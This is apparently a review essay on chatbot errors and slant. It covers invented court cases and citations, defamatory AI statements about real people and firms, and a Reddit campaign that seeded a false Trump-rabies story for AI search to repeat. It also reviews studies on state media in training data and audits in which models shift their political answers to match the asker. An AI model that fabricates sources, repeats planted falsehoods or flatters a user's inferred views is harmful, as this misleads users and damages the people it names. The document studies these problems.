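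Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, because the software has to interpret both. Oumi used its own model for this and checked the model's verdicts by hand on 25 summaries. It found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but at roughly three claims per summary, the check covered only about 75 claims, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. Zhao and colleagues consider detecting real references that don't support their claims an open problem. Khan and Bhuyan's test of faithfulness requires control over the documents the model receives, which outsiders don't normally have with a commercial chatbot.

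### Harm to readers and to the named source

A citation suggests that a claim would hold up if checked, even to readers who never open the source. Including links is a poor guide to accuracy. In the February 2026 test based on BBC articles, GPT-5 included a link in 98% of its responses but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often, in 85%, and ranked third.

False assurance matters most when someone has to act quickly. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references for neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injuries and strokes. It found that 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok were invented, including clinical trials and guideline updates that don't exist. Relying on an invented trial is worse than misreading an author's name because it leaves the doctor without evidence.

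Errors can damage the named source's reputation. SVT's evaluator called the answer about Orbán "deeply troubling" because it presented a news organisation as a party to a political dispute. The BBC has warned that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites it, even when the answer is wrong. The BBC may then share the blame for the error.

Publishers can also lose readers. Bridgman and Owen judged that, with search turned on, between 54% (ChatGPT) and 81% (Gemini) of responses covered enough of an article's distinctive reporting to reduce the need to visit it. They didn't measure visits, so the loss of readers is an inference. Blocking a chatbot's crawler doesn't necessarily help. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News, so the link went to Yahoo.

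## Cases from courts, workplaces and people falsely described

In 2023 two New York lawyers, representing a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury, cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for the research because, they said, their firm's limited subscription made federal precedents hard to find. ChatGPT supplied cases such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations and internal citations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

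Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* that June. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and punished them for persisting in the error as well as for making it.

Lawyers can now encounter invented cases in AI-generated search answers, without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

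### What a database of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. His database covers decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing. The court must also have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed, an exception he calls a judgement call.

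The database listed 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), about 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen, though, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

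The fall may be smaller than it looks. The database gained about 1,620 entries between late December and 23 November, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so are probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and late finds are likely to raise the recent figures too. The final quarter's figure of 117 also covers less than eight weeks, and at that pace the full quarter would reach about 200.

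The errors may also be getting harder to notice. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Searching for a case by name can reveal that it was invented, but not that a quotation from a real case is false.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the AI tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model, but between 30 and 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has compiled the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), in which 64% of the 100 entries involve people without a lawyer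 and 18% involve lawyers or law firms. Lee warns that the tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents and doesn't establish which group makes more errors.

*Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) reports that 90% of sanctioned filings came from solo lawyers or small firms, and points out that large firms have research databases and staff to review drafts. This is a plausible reason for small practices to be sanctioned more often, but the 90% figure doesn't show that they are unless we also know their share of all filings.

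*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares roughly 955 documented US cases with the 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. The 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate doesn't measure how risky it is for a lawyer to use a chatbot. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody caught, as Clio acknowledges.

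Invented cases do sometimes get past a judge. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out an order in which a judge had sided with a party who seemed to have relied on them. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind.

Court decisions show that invented cases reach judges and what happens next, but they can't show how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, much as Zhao and colleagues did with academic references. Charlotin himself concludes, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

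### False statements about people and firms

Unlike a lawyer who chooses to risk using a chatbot, the people it describes may never have used it.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host uninvolved in the case, of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl checked the real complaint and didn't publish the claim, according to the legal blog post *Walters v. OpenAI*. Walters still sued OpenAI, in what appears to be the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports.

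Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts. Former customers told the company that they had backed out after Google searches returned a false statement that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general's case was against other companies in solar finance, as TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* explains.

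Wolf River alleges that none of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries made the accusation, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. If so, the system may have retrieved accurate pages about the real lawsuit and then linked that lawsuit to the wrong firm. Wolf River sued in a state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to a federal court. In June 2026 TechHelp still described the false statement as an allegation.

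Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results* reports that the story was completely false but included real details, such as the city where he was born. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes Holmen's fear that readers would assume "there is no smoke without fire".

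The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf on 20 March 2025, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, with no update since June 2025. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the web.

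Walters and Holmen each complained about a single answer, and neither case shows that other users received the same one. Wolf River's allegation is more serious in this respect because it involves several customers who saw the false statement and acted on it.

### An airline, a consultancy and a search engine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

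Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* treats the case as the clearest example of a company having to answer for its chatbot. The case is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt asked his question shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked.

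In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to the country's employment department on the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The firm maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations, which would mean that these didn't depend on the invented references.

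A false answer can also come from a joke. In June 2026, an AI summary by Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. According to the summary, JD Vance, the vice-president, had infected him and then died of it too.

The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members write false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A site called WKNA 49 then published it as news. Search Assist cited WKNA 49 alongside an ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who died of rabies and didn't mention Trump.

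WKNA 49 did publish the claim, so the error was retrieving and trusting it. The ABC citation was a misattribution that made the story look as though a national broadcaster had confirmed it. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died of Rabies*, Dellinger (2026) blames both the Reddit campaign and poor aggregation of sources. He also notes that DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI.

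DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and fixed the result.

### The check that somebody skipped

The false statements in these cases contained details that normally come from looking something up. ChatGPT included citations in the court opinions it invented, and put Holmen's real birthplace in a false story about a murder. Most of the statements also appeared somewhere people had reason to trust, such as a court filing, an airline's own website or the top of a page of search results.

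In most of these cases, someone could have found the error in minutes. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cited cases and couldn't find them. Moffatt could have followed the link to the airline's policy, and a reader of the rabies story could have opened the ABC report. Riehl did check, and the claim about Walters never reached his readers. But the person harmed isn't always the one who skipped the check. Customers had already cancelled by the time Wolf River found out about the false statement and could try to correct it.

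This pattern partly reflects how cases come to light. A false answer becomes a case only after somebody checks it, so errors that are easy to check are probably overrepresented. The cases also can't show whether people usually skip such checks, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Who answers for a statement that nobody intended

One argument for holding users responsible for chatbot errors is that companies warn them answers may be wrong, and lawyers already have a duty to check what they sign. Courts have generally agreed when the user is a lawyer. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. In June the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, both courts indicated that they might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more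 candid.

The duty still applies when lawyers use specialised software. When a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a legal research tool, the Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even with products from trusted legal suppliers.

Penalties vary, and they don't always work. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* recounts a bankruptcy case in which the Seventh Circuit's majority only urged the lawyer to take care, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations. An Alabama lawyer who was told he had cited an invented precedent promised not to do it again, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the state's supreme court sanctioned him in April 2026.

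Making the user responsible is reasonable when the user can read the warning and look up the case. It does less to protect someone like Walters, who was the subject of the answer and couldn't check it before Riehl saw it. Walters argued that disclaimers shouldn't excuse defamation and called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

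Judge Cason disagreed, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could be inaccurate, and he admitted that he hadn't believed the output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host’s Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports that Walters's claim also failed because he couldn't show "actual malice". As a public figure, he had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That test of the publisher's state of mind is hard to meet when software writes the statement and nobody at the company has read it.

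The ruling on disclaimers may not help Google much against Wolf River, because Riehl had access to the real complaint and didn't believe the summary, while Wolf River says its customers believed what they read. Other lawsuits have not yet resolved the question. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, dropped a suit against Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He then sued Google in October 2025 over other statements, according to Claims Journal (2026).

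In 2026, a Munich court rejected the argument that disclaimers relieve a company of responsibility for its AI's errors. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to people searching for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched with that word, Google's AI summary described the company as known for dubious business practices. The court found that the summary had confused the publishers with other firms, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

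Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor's report for the German broadcaster DW, the judges replied that the summary was a complete statement in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. They ordered Google to stop making the false claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

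Holmen's complaint relies on the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, so it doesn't depend on what readers believe. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) treats the false output as inaccurate personal data. A breach can bring a fine of up to 4% of a company's global annual turnover. noyb argues that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*.

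This approach is technically difficult. In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts. A strict accuracy rule might therefore require companies to stop their chatbots from answering many questions about private individuals. Refusing to answer would not have harmed Holmen, but chatbots that refused such questions would also withhold correct answers about other people.

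The defence that nobody intended a statement weakens once someone has reported it. The German publishers sent Google a formal warning, which gave it a chance to correct the error, but a search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

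## From slanted training data to slanted answers: corpus studies and training experiments

Readers can catch an invented court case by checking the cited source, but they can rarely detect slant this way, because every sentence in a slanted answer can be true. To find where a slant comes from, researchers have to examine the model's training data and test how its answers change when that data changes.

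### How training text becomes lopsided without malice

A developer can end up with slanted training data just by downloading whatever text is available. Which text is free and how often it is copied both matter, as do who writes the web, what filters remove and what raters prefer. Many newspapers charge for their articles or block crawlers, while state-run outlets usually publish theirs for free. A news agency report that 200 sites reprint can enter the data many times. Developers remove duplicate pages, but passages pasted into different pages often remain.

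Suppose people write 50 articles for a policy and 50 against it in some language. Censors remove 40 of the critical articles, and other sites reprint each favourable article once. A developer who collects everything that remains gets 100 favourable articles and 10 critical ones, although opinion was evenly divided.

A model can then enlarge the tilt. If 60% of the texts favour answer A and 40% favour B, a well-trained model gives A a probability of about 0.6. How often users get A depends on how the system picks its words. Most systems have a setting called temperature, *T*, that controls how strongly they prefer likelier words. If the answer turns on a single word, then

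share of answers that are A = 0.6^(1/*T*) / (0.6^(1/*T*) + 0.4^(1/*T*))

Suppose 60% of the writers in the training text give answer A to a question and 40% give answer B. A model that has learned these proportions answers A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. At zero it always gives the most likely answer, so every user gets A and none sees the view held by 40% of the writers. A model can avoid this by answering that opinion is divided, but only if its training makes that reply more likely than A.

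### Following Chinese state media into the models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most complete attempt to follow one body of text from its source to a chatbot's answers. The researchers chose China partly because they could trace its government's influence on the news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, and earlier research had identified about 530,000 articles based on them. The team added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the combined set state-coordinated media.

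The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages that developers can use for pretraining. They compared sequences of five words and counted a page as a match if the overlap was large enough to suggest copying. About 3.1 million of 189 million Chinese-language pages, or 1.64%, matched. The share was higher among pages containing political keywords, such as the names of leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24%. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

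Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had repeated the official wording, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of the matching pages.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the study's researchers write that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. This overstates the imbalance because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web, but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio was 12.

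Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether these companies' models had memorised any state-coordinated phrases. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web pages, and gave five models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but the test can't show how much state-coordinated text the data contained or whether it affected any answers.

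Newer models complete more of the phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website that covers 2026 models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The new models were told to continue the text without commentary and could write replies four times as long, and a match anywhere in the reply counted as a success. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within one model is safer than comparing older models with newer ones, since the same rules apply to both kinds.

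### What happened when researchers added the text

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training text. They trained one copy on scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages without state-coordinated text. All the copies then went through the same post-training in English.

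The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Training on the unscripted articles or the random web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

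The 80% figure measures only how often the answers shifted, but some shifted a long way. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. After further training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered, "China is a democratic country". A copy trained on the same number of random web pages still called China an autocratic state.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect compared with commercial training. Models tend to be influenced most by the text they were trained on last, and here that text was concentrated state media. Commercial developers mix state media with trillions of words of other text. The team therefore describes the result as evidence of a plausible mechanism. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, led to the same conclusions.

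The added text affected answers in Chinese more than answers in most other languages. If commercial models work the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each answer was originally in. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

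When language models were the judges, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, higher than for the same companies' smaller models. The team found the same slant with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Another possible explanation is that people who write in Chinese view China more warmly than people who write in English, whatever the state publishes. The comparison between languages can't rule this out. The training experiment provides some evidence against it, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, but the experiment used a small model under artificial conditions.

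### Whether the pattern extends beyond China

If state control of the media is the cause, the same pattern should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues tested this for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer. In the countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. The team reports in Good Authority that a later test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries gave the same result.

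This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much people there write online. English-language coverage of authoritarian governments may also be unusually harsh, which would create a gap even if the answers in the national language were balanced. To test this, the team replaced English with Spanish and then Chinese as the comparison language for a sample of the questions. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet in the Chinese comparison.

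*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, released October 2026) measured how much state media there is in training text worldwide. The researchers searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open pretraining collections, for pages from known state media sites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing copies from repeated crawls. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls each outlet's editorial decisions.

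| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those pages from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

Belarusian and Nynorsk depend on state media to almost the same extent, but all the Nynorsk pages come from independent outlets. We therefore can't infer much about slant from the overall share of state media unless we also know who controls the outlets.

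For Chinese, the share was 0.2%, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX. The two studies used different collections and lists of outlets, but much of the gap probably comes from how they identified pages. Li and colleagues used web addresses, which misses copies on other sites. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found were on known government and news sites, and counting those alone would also have given a share of about 0.2%.

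Among English state media pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because pages from independent state media became rarer. State-controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent ones shrank from about 0.22% to 0.01%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers opting out of web crawling, which independent outlets did far more often. An earlier shift, in 2016, came instead from an increase in state-controlled pages.

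The 93% also depends on how the researchers classified the outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year. In 2025, the database they used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. The agency accounts for about 9 million of the English pages, more than all of Russia's outlets combined. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

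State media can also affect answers through retrieval, even when it isn't in the training text. Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country disputed territories belong to, using a system that first retrieved state media articles. Russian outlets, for example, wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had annexed it. Answers differed most between languages when the system retrieved only English-language articles from the country whose language the question was in. They were more consistent when it retrieved articles from all the countries claiming the territory.

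Retrieving state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2, compared with no retrieval. Li and colleagues call this a loss of factuality, but that term is too strong for disagreement with Wikipedia over who owns a disputed territory. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised the score in 7 of 8 set-ups, but the reference answers also came from Wikipedia.

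### Left and right in the training text

State media makes up a small part of most collections, and much of the debate about slant concerns ordinary party politics. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They sampled the documents from the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

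About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training text, available only for OLMo 3, contained less political content but was more lopsided. In the examples that teach the model how to answer, the ratio was 6.3 to 1. The sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

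The researchers then compared the text with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. They asked whether the models agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, for example that childcare should be free for three days a week. The models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training text (0.88 on average). For OLMo 3, the correlation was about 0.91 before post-training and reached 0.96 after training on example answers.

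These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining collections have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model that correlates at 0.92 with its own training text must therefore correlate at 0.77 or more with another model's training text. The study shows that the text and the answers lean the same way, but Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that changing the text would change the answers.

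### The case that post-training is responsible

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that slant between countries comes mainly from post-training. They compared seven base models, which had only been pretrained, with the chat models their developers made from them. The developers were Meta and Google in the United States, Mistral in France, and four Chinese companies.

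The test used short invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters the airspace of a country, which shoots it down, killing the crew. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any preference for the aggressor or the defender, and kept the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually gave consistent results.

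They measured preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing China and the probability of choosing the other country. Zero means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, close to neutral, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards its developer's side. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. If the direction of each shift were random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that included the size of the shifts gave a stronger result. Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China after post-training.

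Qwen's preference for China was also much weaker when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It then chose China almost exactly as often as the other country, although its underlying probabilities still favoured China. An ordinary user would get a reply with reasoning more often than a bare letter, so the headline figure probably overstates the preference users encounter.

The base models' neutrality is uncertain too. A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer multiple-choice questions, so it may contain associations that the test doesn't detect. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training might reveal an existing slant instead of creating one. They also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects that Chinese state media says the most about.

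Their own figures give some support to Waight and colleagues' pretraining explanation. All seven base models, which had not been post-trained, were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as that explanation predicts. The average difference was 0.32 log-odds. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way only one time in 64. The differences are much smaller than Qwen's shift after post-training, and the translations, which Claude produced, could have caused some of them.

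Post-training can slant a model even when nobody intends it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave GPT-4.1 extra training on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right but were factually defensible. The model's answers then shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. A company that trains a model on its workplace policies could therefore change the model's politics by accident.

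### What would separate the two causes

The two explanations are compatible, since pretraining text could make answers differ between languages while post-training makes them differ between developers. Waight and colleagues' results fit this. GPT-4o was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both languages.

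The existing experiments each change one stage of training. Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same, and the answers changed. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, with the same pretraining text, and the answers changed again. To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the percentage of answers favourable to a government:

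| | Post-training by team X | Post-training by team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining without state media | 40% | 60% |
| Pretraining with state media | 50% | 90% |

Including state media in the pretraining text adds 10 percentage points with team X's post-training and 30 with team Y's. In this example, the effect of the pretraining text depends on the post-training, so it makes no sense to ask which stage is "the" cause. If the last figure were 70%, the two effects would add up.

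Waight and colleagues say that training many large models from scratch is too expensive. Bladon and Bent recommend a cheaper method, which is to test saved versions of an open model from each stage of its training. Ceron and colleagues did this for party politics with OLMo 3 and found that the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though less consistently. Nobody appears to have done the same for attitudes to countries. The test would need to work equally well on base and chat models, or a change in how the model handles the questions could be mistaken for a change in its preferences.

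Tests of finished products can't separate the causes of a slant. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". Apart from English, the models most often chose Russian. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the training text, safety training or something else.

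### Biased compared with what?

Training text, like a single answer, can only be called biased relative to a baseline. A corpus with 1.7 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one is slanted if the baseline is equal numbers, but it might be about right if the baseline is the views of voters in a particular country.

Whether an answer counts as left- or right-leaning depends on where the centre is placed. Ceron and colleagues counted support for stronger environmental protection as left-leaning, but in some countries conservative parties support it too. They avoid calling the models' positions "bias" because the word suggests something that needs correcting. They also argue that complete neutrality is impossible, since giving every view equal room would mean including defences of Nazism.

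The comparisons between languages have the same difficulty. When the Chinese answer about Xi Jinping is warmer than the English one, at least one of them must differ from any fixed standard, but the comparison doesn't show which. Slant is easier to identify when the question is largely factual, such as whether a country's courts can overrule its leader, because an answer that gets it wrong is false as well as slanted. Facts alone can't settle whether that leader has done more good than harm.

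Who controls a source is a more practical test of slant than whether its text is balanced. Readers may disagree about how favourable an account of a government should be, but many would want to know if that government wrote it. They usually can't tell from a chatbot's answer, because the wording has passed through thousands of web pages and a model.

### What disclosure and rebalancing could achieve

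Waight et al. and Ceron et al. both call for developers to be more open about their training text. With access to it, outsiders could count state media directly instead of inferring its presence from memorised phrases, and check whether an unexpected slant matches a particular source. But if Bladon and Bent are even partly right, a list of pretraining sources would not be enough. Developers would also have to publish their post-training examples and their instructions for the people who rate answers, which most developers keep private.

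Rebalancing the training data is difficult. Removing every state media page from the Uyghur collection would remove nearly a fifth of its text, including pages from independent outlets as well as state-controlled ones. Blocking only the state-controlled sites would leave copies of their material on other sites. Software could search for the official wording, as Waight and colleagues did, but it would also flag articles that quote a government in order to criticise it. Adding independent journalism would help, but many of its publishers have opted out of crawling, so developers would probably have to pay for it.

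Telling a trained model to be neutral helps only somewhat. When Bladon and Bent instructed Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China on which country had acted more justifiably fell from +3.09 to +1.37. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested models on historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently, and also found that simple instructions had a limited effect. A company could make the answers match across languages by translating every question into English first, but users everywhere would then get whatever slant the English answers have.

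Rebalancing also does little to stop a model from amplifying a slant in its training data. If a developer changed the texts from 60–40 to 51–49 in favor of answer A, a system that always gives the most likely answer would still give A every time. Training the model to describe the disagreement would better represent the 49%, though someone would still have to decide which questions are open.

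## Audits of which viewpoints and sources chatbots favour

The developer's standing instructions and web search also affect how a chatbot leans, so auditors test the finished product. Some give it political questionnaires, some compare its responses to matching requests from opposite political sides, and some ask people from different parties to rate its answers. These methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

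### Questionnaires and the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three questionnaires. One was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The other two came from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They were a 25-item test that sorts people into political types and a set of 1,540 survey questions for which Pew has Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

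All six models leaned left on all three. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties.

The researchers then repeated the questions with one sentence in front: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, it rose to between 85% and 93%. The rise was smaller than the fall partly because a model that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points.

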